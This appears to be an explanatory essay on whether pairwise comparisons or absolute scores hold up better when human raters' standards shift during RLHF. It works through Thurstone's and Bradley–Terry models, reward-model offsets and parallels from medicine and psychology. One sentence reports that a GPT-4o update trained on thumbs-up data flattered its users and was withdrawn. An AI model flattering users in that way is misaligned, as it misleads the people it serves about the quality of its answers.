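# Pairwise comparisons versus absolute scales when rater standards move

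## Two ways to ask a rater, and how a standard can move

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems rely on people, called raters or annotators, to judge the systems' outputs. Developers use these judgments both to measure a system and to train it. A rater can judge one output by itself on an absolute scale, or pick the better of two outputs, which is a pairwise comparison. The choice of format matters more because raters' standards can change. AI systems have improved quickly, and people who judge an improving system tend to expect more of it, so an answer that earned praise in 2023 can look mediocre in 2026.

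### One answer, three questions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the reply is short: blot the stain, cover it with salt, then wash the shirt in cold water.

A rater might have to score this reply from 1 to 5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models with human judgments, gives typical wording for such a scale: a 5 is correct, clear and notably helpful, a 3 is acceptable but nothing special, and a 1 is incorrect or unhelpful. The rater finds the reply correct and clear but a bit curt, and gives it a 4. She might instead only have to accept or reject it, as users do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Or she might have to choose between it and a second reply that is friendlier and fuller but leaves out the cold water.

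To score or accept an output, a rater needs a standard, meaning the quality the output must reach to get a certain score or be accepted. Accept/reject needs one such threshold, and a five-point scale needs four. Choosing between two replies needs none, at least in principle, which is why comparisons might hold up better when standards move. But as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. A rater comparing the two replies about the wine would still choose one even if both were wrong.

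A numerical rating can still be a comparison. Lambert also describes a five-point scale on which 1 means that answer A is much better and 5 means that answer B is much better. Developers often discard how much better the answer was and train only on which one the rater preferred. Some developers instead build comparisons from absolute scores, by scoring several answers to the same prompt and pairing the top scorer with a lower one. If the scores in such a pair date from different months, a change in the standard could have decided the winner, even though the dataset looks purely comparative.

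According to Lambert, the common practice is to train on comparisons and keep scores as side information. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. Developers also train on absolute verdicts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional training signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users. Other projects use both formats in sequence. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a workflow in which annotators first check each answer alone for factual grounding, safety and correct format, then rank the answers side by side. This order is sensible because every answer must meet a minimum standard of safety, whereas overall appeal is a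 matter of degree.

### From verdicts to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect raters' judgments of its outputs and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any output a score. When the judgments are comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write that comparisons are practical because people find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

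Developers often repeat this loop many times. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a weekly cycle in which crowdworkers talk to the freshly trained model and supply new preferences. Developers collect new preferences because a model learns more from verdicts on its current outputs than from verdicts on outputs it no longer produces. If the training works, the outputs get better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of the method from Anthropic, reports such a rise in sample quality from one stage of data collection to the next, as scored by the final reward model. So a rater who stays on the job reads better and better answers, and probably uses better chatbots outside work too.

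Old judgments stay in use as new ones arrive. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Meta kept its original comparisons in the data throughout the training of Llama 2. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat model in commercial use, describes a reward model whose training data grow with each new batch. If raters' standards have moved between batches, the reward model learns from two standards at once, and the labels don't record which standard the rater used.

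### What can change in a rater

A year later, the rater might see the same wine-stain reply, unchanged, and give it a 3. Several different changes in her could explain this score, and they wouldn't all affect a comparison in the same way.

A rater may think a reply is as good as she did before but give it a lower score, because she has since read many excellent replies and now saves her 4s for those. This change in the score a rater gives to the same perceived quality is called recalibration.

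Or her priorities may have changed. Suppose she privately marks replies out of ten for accuracy and for style. The short reply gets 8 for accuracy and 4 for style, and the friendly one that forgets the cold water gets 6 and 9. If both criteria count equally, the friendly reply wins by 7.5 to 6. If, after a year of confident chatbot errors, she gives accuracy four-fifths of the weight, the short reply wins by 7.2 to 6.6. This reweighting can affect results in any format, because it changes how good each reply seems to her relative to the other.

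She may also just be reading more carefully. Her threshold for a 4 and her priorities haven't changed, but this time she notices that the reply leaves out what to do if the stain has dried. Closer reading can also change a comparison if one of the two replies has more flaws that are easy to miss. A fluent answer with a buried mistake, for example, would fare worse.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of votes on the public comparison website Chatbot Arena, expresses part of this in symbols. In its notation, *q* is the quality a person perceives in an answer and *r* is the threshold for accepting it. The person accepts the answer if *q* is at least *r*, and prefers A to B if *q* is higher for A than for B. Recalibration changes *r*, so it can affect acceptance but not preference, whereas scrutiny changes *q* and can affect both. Chen and colleagues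 use "pickier" for either change, which is reasonable if the question is whether people have become harder to satisfy, but choosing between the two formats requires distinguishing these changes.

Reweighting also moves *q*, and in principle one can detect it. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, separate raters' strictness from the weight they give each criterion. Their raters score research ideas on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and give each idea an overall mark. A shift in the marks for an unchanged idea suggests a change in strictness, although closer reading could also cause it. They estimate the weights by fitting the overall mark to the eight scores, then check whether the weights differ between two dates.

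Sometimes a rater's list of criteria grows. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the term "criteria drift" for changes in criteria that grading causes, such as when a person sees a new type of bad output and adds a criterion to catch it. One can treat this as an extreme case of reweighting, in which a criterion's weight rises from zero.

These changes are not necessarily errors. A rater who has learned to spot invented references judges better than before, and a developer who adjusted her later verdicts to match her earlier ones would discard what she had learned. Pure recalibration, however, changes what the score means without telling the developer anything new about the output.

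### The parallel with response shift

Medical researchers have also faced a version of this problem. Patients with life-threatening illnesses sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life. In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) explained such reports by a change in what patients' self-evaluations mean. They called this change response shift, a term education researchers had coined in 1979, and traced it to recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization.

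*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of three kinds of shift. The first is recalibration. A man rates his chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable, but after a kidney-stone attack teaches him what severe pain is, he rates the same back pain 3. The second is reprioritization, as when a person comes to value friendships above physical fitness after a crippling car accident. The third, reconceptualization, changes what the question is about. For example, someone who has been through depression may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health, where before it seemed purely physical.

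Recalibration and reprioritization carry over to raters almost unchanged, though "reweighting" is a plainer name for the second. A rater who comes to understand "helpful" differently has gone through something like reconceptualization. The triggers also look similar. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of qualitative health studies, links recalibration to patients' comparisons with their own earlier health and with people in poorer health. Raters can similarly compare a chatbot with earlier chatbots and with its rivals.

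A patient reports on a condition that nobody else can feel, so self-reports have, as Vanier and colleagues put it, "no external standard of known accuracy". When a pain score falls, the pain may have eased or the patient's standard may have moved. One traditional remedy is to ask patients afterwards to rate how they had been before, but this relies on memory. An AI output, by contrast, is text that a developer can store, show again a year later, and show to someone else. Some criteria, such as whether a program runs, also have an outside check, but tone and tact do not.

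This difference makes the rater's case much easier to study. Vanier and colleagues now define response shift as observed change that is not fully explained by change in the thing measured, and they treat the three sources as ways it can arise. When the output being rated is unchanged, any systematic movement in the verdicts must come from the raters or the conditions they work in.

The three sources in the medical scheme also don't cover a rater who keeps her standard and priorities but notices more.

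### A changed rater or a changed pool

Average ratings can also change when no individual rater's standard has. If a company replaces half of a lenient team with stricter raters, the average score drops. Research on online reviews, which Chen and colleagues draw on, has found that early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do, so an unchanged product's ratings can fall as more people buy it.

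A new pool of annotators can change what the ratings measure as well as their average. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative, another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third who takes it to mean actionable. They argue that such people are measuring different things under one label. Replacing annotators who value information with those who value emotional support may change the winners of pairwise comparisons too. Retesting individual annotators would not reveal the problem, because each could apply her own reading of the word consistently.

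Telling the two explanations apart requires following the same raters over time. Harsh newcomers are weak evidence for either, because they may be stricter by temperament or may have used better chatbots before they arrived. The remedies also differ, since keeping a stable team guards against a changing pool but does nothing about raters whose standards change together.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) similarly distinguishes lasting differences among raters from shifts in one rater's state, such as the effect of prolonged stressful work. In its model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends on her state, and the reward model learns the average over all the states in the data. Random variation in state averages out as labels accumulate, but collecting more labels does not remove a lasting shift in one direction. The paper offers this as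 a hypothesis to test, so it is not evidence that comparisons drift, but it is a fair reason not to assume that they can't. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences among the field's open questions.

### The claim

The claim at issue is that when people judge the same outputs at two dates, and their standards have changed in between, their choices between two outputs shift less than their scores or accept/reject verdicts on single outputs. "Shift" here means systematic movement in one direction, not the random noise that every format has. The claim is only about steadiness, and a very steady format could still leave out something a developer needs to know.

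Supporters of comparisons argue that a rater judges both outputs by the same standard, so a change in the standard cancels out. Defenders of scores answer that the overall level of quality cancels out too. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons can only identify differences in reward, and a developer may need to know whether any of the outputs is good. A third view is that the two methods differ less than they seem to, because a rater who gives an answer a 3 is already comparing it with other answers she remembers. On this view, the choice is between having the developer supply the answer to compare against and having the rater recall one.

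## The case for comparisons: a shared shift in standard cancels out

The case for comparisons is that when a rater becomes stricter, both outputs in a pair lose equally, so the difference between them stays the same. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the mathematics of such judgments in 1927, with handwriting and lifted weights in mind, and AI developers still train reward models with a similar formula. The same mathematics shows which changes in a rater do not cancel out.

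### Thurstone's law

When Thurstone taught at the University of Chicago, the standard exercise was to judge which of two weights felt heavier. He later recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that it was more interesting to ask students which of two offences was more serious. He tabulated how often they chose each offence over each of the others. It then took him many months to find a theory that could restore any figure erased from the table, which he published in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927).

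He started from the fact that a judge who compares the same two handwriting specimens twice may prefer a different one each time. The excellence she perceives in a specimen must therefore vary. The most common value is the specimen's scale value, *S*, and the standard deviation is its dispersion, *σ*.

When she compares two specimens, she picks whichever seems better at that moment. Over many occasions the perceived difference averages *S*₁ − *S*₂, but it varies, because both perceptions vary. If the scale values are far apart relative to this variation, the better specimen wins almost every time. If they are close, the verdicts split nearly evenly. Thurstone's law runs this reasoning backwards, from the share of wins to the distance:

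*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ · √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂)

Here *x*₁₂ is specimen 1's share of wins, converted into standard deviations on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 64% gives about 0.35, 84% gives about 1, and any share below 50% gives a negative number. The square root is the standard deviation of the perceived difference. The letter *r* is the correlation between the two fluctuations, that is, how far the judge tends to see more than usual in one specimen when she sees more than usual in the other. (It has nothing to do with the acceptance threshold for which Chen and colleagues use the same letter.)

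The rater's generosity enters the formula through *r*. Thurstone writes that someone who looks at two specimens "in a mood slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily" may perceive more excellence than usual in both. Suppose each dispersion is 1 and mood accounts for half of each specimen's variance. Then *r* is 0.5, and the expression under the root is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. This remaining variance is the 0.5 from each specimen that mood does not cause. The variance caused by mood has cancelled out, but a mark for either specimen alone would still contain all of it.

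Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone. This makes *r* negative. If 64% of verdicts favour specimen 1, the gap is 0.5 when *r* is zero but 0.61 when *r* is −0.5, so contrast exaggerates the gap. He expected this effect to be strong for weights and shades of gray, and slight for complicated things such as handwriting or children's drawings. It may also be slight for AI outputs, which are complicated too, but judging a pair is still not quite the same as judging each output alone.

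The full equation has too many unknowns to solve without further assumptions, and Thurstone set out five cases. In Case I, a single judge compares every pair many times, and *r* is the same for all pairs. This takes at least five specimens, which yield ten observed win rates for nine unknowns. Case II extends the law to a group whose members each judge every pair once. Case III sets *r* to zero. Case IV adds that the dispersions don't differ much, which makes the equation linear. Case V makes them all equal, and with that common dispersion as the unit of measurement the law shrinks to

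*S*₁ − *S*₂ = 1.4142 · *x*₁₂

where 1.4142 is the square root of 2. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but it is enough to show what happens when a standard rises.

### A worked example

Suppose output A has a scale value of 0.5 and output B a value of 0, each with a dispersion of 1. The gap of 0.5, divided by 1.4142, is 0.35 standard deviations, so A wins about 64% of comparisons.

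Now suppose the rater judges each output alone, and accepts it if the quality she perceives reaches her standard. With a standard of 0, she accepts A 69% of the time and B 50% of the time. A year of better chatbots then raises her standard to 0.6. She now accepts A only 46% of the time and B 27% of the time, although neither output has changed. A still beats B in 64% of comparisons, because that calculation doesn't use her standard. We could also describe the change as her perceiving 0.6 less quality in everything she reads. The gap between A and B is still (0.5 − 0.6) − (0 − 0.6) = 0.5.

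Meanwhile the developer has produced a better output, C, with a scale value of 1.1.

| Output | Scale value | Acceptance rate, standard 0 | Acceptance rate, standard 0.6 | Win rate against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 50% | 27% | 36% |
| A | 0.5 | 69% | 46% | n/a |
| C | 1.1 | 86% | 69% | 66% |

Under the new standard, the rater accepts C 69% of the time, as often as she accepted A a year earlier. A developer who tracked acceptance rates would see no change and might conclude that a year's work had achieved nothing. But in side-by-side comparisons, C beats A about 66% of the time.

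The comparisons in this example also allow a check that a single set of scores does not. If C is 0.6 above A and A is 0.5 above B, then C should be 1.1 above B and beat it 78% of the time. If raters prefer C to B at a clearly different rate, a single quality scale with equal dispersions doesn't describe their judgments. Thurstone valued such checks highly because his unit of measurement was, in his words, "frankly subjective" and had no physical measurement behind it.

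However, comparisons measure distance well only between outputs that are fairly close. An output with a value of 4 would beat A 99.3% of the time, and one with a value of 5 would beat it 99.9% of the time. A few careless clicks could hide that difference. Thurstone therefore gave less weight to win rates near 0% or 100% when he calculated scale values. To measure several years of progress, a developer would do better to compare each system with its near predecessors than the newest with the oldest.

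### The Bradley–Terry model and reward models

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. It gives every item a strength, *u*, and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = *e*^(*u*_A) / (*e*^(*u*_A) + *e*^(*u*_B)) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*u*_A − *u*_B))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 0.57 gives the 64% of the worked example. The curve is logistic and Thurstone's is normal, but the two have nearly the same shape. Adding any constant to both strengths multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the probability stays the same. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that chess ratings work in a similar way, in that the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

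In a reward model, a neural network supplies the strengths. Liu and colleagues write that developers usually build this network by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. They train it on pairs of responses in which a rater has already chosen the winner. Suppose the network gives the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.7. The formula turns the difference of 0.5 into a 62% chance of the rater's verdict. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that chance, here 0.47. Had the rater chosen the other response, the chance would have been 38% and the loss 0.97. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, which tends to raise the winners' numbers and lower the losers'. The adjustment is strongest for pairs where the network had given the loser the higher number.

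If the network had given the two responses 11.2 and 10.7, the loss would have been the same. Comparisons therefore leave the zero point of the scale undetermined, but they also let developers pool data from raters of unequal strictness. Under pure recalibration, a lenient rater's comparisons from 2023 and a severe rater's from 2026 can go into the same dataset, and nobody has to estimate how severe either rater was. With scores, a developer would have to estimate each rater's offset at each date or train on a mixture of standards.

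### When the subtraction works

The shift cancels out if the rater holds both outputs to the same standard, judges them at the same time, and uses the same criteria as she did earlier. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

Some developers build pairs from separate scores, and the shift in standard does not cancel if those scores were given at different times. In the worked example, A stood 0.5 above the old standard, and C stands 0.5 above the new one. Pairing their stored scores would give a tie, although a direct comparison would favour C. An output worth 0.9 stands only 0.3 above the new standard, so it would score lower than A, even though it would win 61% of direct comparisons with A.

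A rater may also raise her standard for only one of the two outputs. Suppose she recognises A as the work of a newer system, expects more of it, and marks it down by 0.6, while she judges B as before. A's effective value falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so it wins 47% of the time instead of 64%. Hiding the systems' names reduces this bias, though raters can still recognise a system by its style.

In the model Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, a rater's state does not affect a comparison if it adds the same amount to both responses' strengths, but it does if it favours one kind of response. For instance, raters under prolonged strain might come to reward intense emotional validation, and some annotators may carry such strain from shifts spent labelling disturbing material. Most public evidence of strain among these workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, so it is unclear how far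 it extends to preference ranking.

Changed criteria are the most serious exception, because they can reverse a preference, as with the two replies about the wine stain. Suppose that, on the same scale as before, A is worth 2 for accuracy and 0 for style, and B the reverse. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and style 0.4 values A at 1.2 and B at 0.8, and prefers A 61% of the time. If the weights change to 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for style, she values B at 1.2 and A at 0.8, and prefers B 61% of the time. If her standard is 1 at both dates, her average acceptance rate for the two outputs would stay at 50% even though her preference reversed.

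A change in how raters weight the criteria can reverse a comparison only when the pair involves a trade-off. If A is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on one, no change in weights can put B ahead. Among pairs with trade-offs, the close calls reverse most easily. Unfortunately, these may also be the pairs that developers most want raters to settle, since any sensible judge can pick between a good answer and a plainly worse one.

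A developer can even change the criteria on purpose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For the final evaluation, they asked labelers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness instead, "since this is what we really care about". If a user asks for something harmful, and one response complies while the other declines, labelers can pick opposite winners under the two instructions, even if they have not become stricter or more lenient.

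Hiring new raters can shift a group's weights in the same way, even if no rater changes her mind. Thurstone thought it safe to assume that a group's perceptions followed a normal curve only "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. In his later account, he noted that people's feelings about oysters or artichokes don't cluster around a middle value. By then he had moved to a method that assumed a normal curve only for one person's repeated judgments.

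Unlike strictness, a rater's carefulness affects win rates, though it doesn't reverse them. If the rater reads more attentively and both dispersions fall from 1 to 0.5, A beats B 76% of the time instead of 64%. If fatigue doubles the dispersions to 2, A wins 57% of the time. A is ahead in every case because its scale value is higher. But the Bradley–Terry model has no separate parameter for noise, so a reward model fitted to the careful rater's verdicts would put the two outputs 1.15 apart, about twice the 0.57 it would learn from her earlier ones. This affects training because developers balance reward against a penalty for straying from the original model, and wider reward gaps count for more against that penalty.

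Unequal dispersions can also mislead someone who ranks outputs by their win rates against a common opponent. A joke that the rater finds very funny on some days and unfunny on others might have a scale value of 0.6 and a dispersion of 2. It would beat B 61% of the time, less often than A does, even though it would beat A slightly more than half the time.

### Why RLHF adopted comparisons

The papers that established RLHF used comparisons mainly because people found them easier. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. A typical choice took three to five seconds, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 of them. They write that they asked for comparisons mainly because people found it "much easier" to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They found this especially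 true of the robot tasks and of new behaviours such as the backflip. Few people have a settled standard for scoring a robot's backflip out of ten.

This is a report of experience, and the paper gives no figures for the consistency of human scores. Christiano and colleagues also tested the format by replacing the human raters with a program that used the true reward to supply either comparisons or exact totals. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. Because the program's standard could not shift with mood or rising expectations, the experiment shows how well a network learns from each format but not how steadily people use it.

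Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In a footnote, they justify choosing comparisons over Likert scores (ratings on a numbered scale) by citing *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), which is about evaluating chatbots rather than training them.

Li and colleagues had annotators read two complete conversations side by side and choose, for example, which speaker they would prefer to talk to at length. They objected to numerical scores for two reasons. First, annotators differ in how generous they are and how widely they spread their marks. Second, the first systems an annotator sees influence her later marks, so scores from different papers are not comparable, and researchers have to re-test old systems whenever they test a new one. The second objection is close to the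 problem of moving standards, because the annotator's standard depends on what she has already seen.

Their experiments, though, mostly compared side-by-side judgments with scores from earlier papers. The side-by-side judgments detected more differences. On one task, 8 of 10 pairings showed a statistically significant difference, against 6 of 10 with scores. The two formats largely agreed about which systems were better. Li and colleagues also report that repeated runs gave very consistent results, as long as no single worker supplied many of the verdicts. But they did not test the same judges again after those judges' expectations had risen.

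Two chatbot papers make the theoretical argument more directly. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that scoring requires the evaluator "to maintain a consistent standard", while choosing between two conversations is a local judgment that does not. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) adds that comparisons avoid the bias of generous annotators and reduce the effect of contrast with whatever the annotator saw just before. However, contrast can also arise within the pair.

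Stiennon and colleagues' procedures provide a small piece of evidence for this argument. Their labelers compared pairs of summaries on a nine-point confidence scale, from certain that one summary was better to certain that the other was. To identify highly confident verdicts, the researchers had to calculate a separate cut-off for each labeler, at the level where they expected that person's choices to match their own 80% of the time. They therefore had to correct for how each person used the confidence scale, but not for which summary the person chose.

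They also worried that comparisons could be affected by "labeler drift", a gradual shift in labelers' criteria, so they kept repeating one type of comparison to look for it. The preference rate stayed roughly constant. The worry was reasonable, because their instructions asked labelers to give more weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post than to its style, but said they would learn the exact trade-offs through practice and feedback. Labelers who learn the weights this way could well change them as they go. A steady overall rate is some reassurance, but it could hide changes that offset each other.

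In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues stated that their method followed the earlier summarization work, and they did not test comparisons against scores as training data. Their one change to the format was to have each labeler rank four to nine responses to a prompt, to collect data faster. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. They also say that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient" form of feedback, and suggest having labelers edit responses or write critiques of them.

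The three papers give ease, consistency and earlier practice as their reasons for choosing comparisons, and none gives rising standards as a reason. Both language-model papers also used an absolute scale for evaluation, with labelers rating outputs from 1 to 7. Stiennon and colleagues used it for news summaries because their model's summaries were only about half as long as those of the systems they wanted to test it against, which made direct comparison difficult.

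### The position today

Recent accounts repeat the early reasoning with few changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls replacing numerical reward labels with comparisons the central move in RLHF and describes comparing as "often easier and more reliable than absolute scoring".

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, makes the case more explicitly, though for AI judges rather than people. He argues that a 65% win rate keeps its meaning "even if the underlying judge scale compresses, shifts, or changes units". This goes further than the worked example, in which the standard only shifted. If a judge squeezes all its marks into the top of the scale, or switches from marks out of ten to marks out of a hundred, which of two outputs is better does not change. Sood admits that a comparison discards the size of the difference, but sees little loss where that size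 was already unreliable.

Sood's data only partly illustrate the point. He compared a small model's scores for 480 answers with a stronger model's scores, which he treated as the truth. The correlation was only 0.39, and 61% of the small model's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the small model gave two answers different scores, it ordered them correctly 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that it works better as a comparator than as a ruler. But he got these orderings by subtracting separate scores, so the judge never saw two answers together. The compressed scale therefore hurts these comparisons too, by producing ties that a direct choice might have broken. Counting ties as half right lowers the accuracy to 64%. The data also come from a single period, so they can't show whether a judge's verdicts stay consistent over time.

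Sood himself limits the claim, noting that a win rate suits a developer who wants to know whether a new system beats the old one often enough to replace it, but that checking a safety threshold requires an absolute measure.

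## The case for scores: a comparison discards the level

Win rates leave out more than the safety threshold, Sood's exception. A developer may also want to know whether a chatbot gives worse tax advice than cooking advice, or whether its best answer to a hard question is any good. Both questions are about the level, meaning how good an output is in itself rather than how it ranks against others. Defenders of scores object that a rater who only compares outputs cannot report the level.

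### The missing origin

Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, pointed out that people may judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive. Comparisons therefore leave out the scale origin, the zero point that separates good from bad. Böckenholt still thought comparisons had distinct advantages over ratings, and proposed three methods that might recover the origin.

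Reward models have the problem in a worse form, because comparisons leave the zero point open separately for every prompt. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the number a reward model gives to answer *y* to prompt *x*. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sums up the Bradley–Terry assumption as "only the reward difference matters". The constant that cancelled out of the Bradley–Terry formula can therefore be a different number, *b*(*x*), for each prompt, as long as it is the same for all answers to that prompt. The difference between two answers becomes

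[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *b*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *y*₂) + *b*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)

so every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the training loss. Here is an example with two prompts and two answers to each.

| Prompt | Rewards | *b*(*x*) | Rewards after the shift | Chance that the first answer wins, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | 1.2 and 0.7 | −3 | −1.8 and −2.3 | 62% |
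| Tax return | 0.4 and −0.6 | +2 | 2.4 and 1.4 | 73% |

Before the shift, both answers about wine outscore both answers about tax. After it, both tax answers outscore both wine answers, and the raters' comparisons fit both sets of scores equally well. A trained network still has some offset for each prompt, but no rater has judged that offset. It comes from the network's starting weights and the way it generalises.

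Ranking more answers at a time doesn't recover the level. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves this for rankings of any length by treating a ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best answer left. An offset added to every answer's reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that gives each choice's probability by the same factor, so it cancels out. The InstructGPT labelers who ranked up to nine responses at a time therefore gave no more information about the level than if they had compared two. Researchers who train agents from preferences sometimes acknowledge this limit. *UBP2* (2026), for example, claims to learn only some reward that would produce the same preferences as the true one.

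A developer cannot set a threshold for "good enough" on a scale without an origin. This matters for best-of-N sampling, a common technique in which a system drafts N answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, object that the winner may be the least bad of a poor batch. A customer-service chatbot that recognised a poor batch could pass the customer to a human instead. They also describe a public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, whose annotators could mark that neither response was valid. Its makers used this label only to remove those cases before training.

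Rho and Lee ran a small simulation in which a language model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier stood in for the human judge. With one draft for each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model approved 104 continuations that the classifier rated unacceptable. With 32 drafts per prompt it approved 210, even though average quality rose. The errors doubled because picking the highest of many noisy estimates favours drafts the model overrates, not because the model lacked a zero point. It had one, since the simulated raters could reject both drafts. Rho and Lee cut the 210 errors to 63 by requiring a higher reward for approval when there were more drafts, but they could calculate the increase only because they knew where zero was.

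The free offset also rules out comparing quality across prompts. A developer can't use such rewards to find the topics on which a chatbot is weakest. If users ask different questions in March than in February, a rise in the average reward may only mean that the March prompts have larger offsets. Two systems that answer the same prompts can still be compared, because each prompt's offset is the same for both.

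### Does the level matter?

Those who favour comparisons can reply that training doesn't need the missing number. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that two reward functions that differ only by a per-prompt offset *b*(*x*) lead to the same ideal model. In the usual set-up, which penalises straying from the original model, the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1 for each prompt. The offset multiplies every result for a prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. This reply is convincing about the ideal model, but it doesn't show whether that model is good enough to release, or what happens during training if nobody watches the level.

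*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a related experiment on whether it matters if both answers in a training pair are good or both are bad. The researchers trained two language models, each once on 2,000 pairs of high-scoring answers and once on 2,000 pairs of low-scoring ones, then measured how often they beat a reference system, adjusting for length. Training on low-scoring pairs gave a slightly higher win rate for one model (2.9% against 2.7%), and training on high-scoring pairs gave a higher one for the other (4.2% against 3.3%). The paper concludes that absolute quality matters much less than the gap within a pair. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the two answers in each pair had identical scores, which left little preference to learn.

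Raters could also compare answers to different prompts. For example, they could judge whether the wine reply answers its question better than the tax reply answers its own. The two prompts' offsets would then no longer cancel, so these verdicts would put all prompts on one scale, with only its zero point undetermined. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends cross-prompt pairs for a different reason. It proves that, under fairly broad assumptions, the answers in these pairs differ more in quality on average, which makes the labels more accurate. But the proof doesn't show how well people can make such comparisons, and comparing stain removal advice with tax advice seems likely to bring back some of the vagueness that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

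The strongest objection is that scores measure the level only relative to the rater's standard, which moves. In the earlier worked example, the acceptance rate stayed at 69% while the outputs improved. That rate still measures how often the current outputs satisfy the current rater, which no win rate does. This may be the right measure for a company that wants to please today's users, even though it also reflects how picky they are. But a safety requirement should not become stricter or looser with the mood of the people who check it.

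### The same problem in personality tests

Psychologists who design personality tests have had a similar argument. Job applicants who rate themselves from 1 to 5 can give themselves high ratings on every desirable trait, and some people use the top of any scale more freely than others. A forced-choice questionnaire prevents both by making the applicant choose between statements such as "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily". Traditional scoring gives a point to the trait behind each chosen statement.

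Suppose applicants answer 30 such pairs that set diligence, friendliness and calm against one another. Every applicant gets 30 points in total, so someone outstanding in all three traits can get the same ten points per trait as someone poor in all three. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. Bürkner (2022) explains in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* that they allow comparisons within a person but not between people. The simulation study *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* adds that the fixed total also distorts estimates of a test's reliability. In a reward model, prompts correspond to applicants and answers to traits, so the developer can tell which answer to a prompt is best but not whether one prompt's answers are better than another's.

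Unlike the traditional scoring, newer statistical models can recover some of the level, and Bürkner works out how much. In these models, each statement has a loading, *λ*, which measures how strongly the trait makes a person want to choose it. A choice between two statements depends on *λ*₁ times the first trait minus *λ*₂ times the second. If the loadings are equal, raising both traits by the same amount changes nothing. The information that one pair gives about the average of the person's two traits is at most

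(*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)² / (2 − *λ*₁² − *λ*₂²)

This is zero for two loadings of 0.8, 0.08 for loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, and about 3.6 for loadings of 0.8 and −0.8. A statement has a negative loading when it describes the lack of a trait, such as "I leave jobs unfinished". Someone who is both friendly and diligent will choose "I make friends easily" over that statement, and someone who is neither may well do the opposite, so the choice gives some information about the person's overall level.

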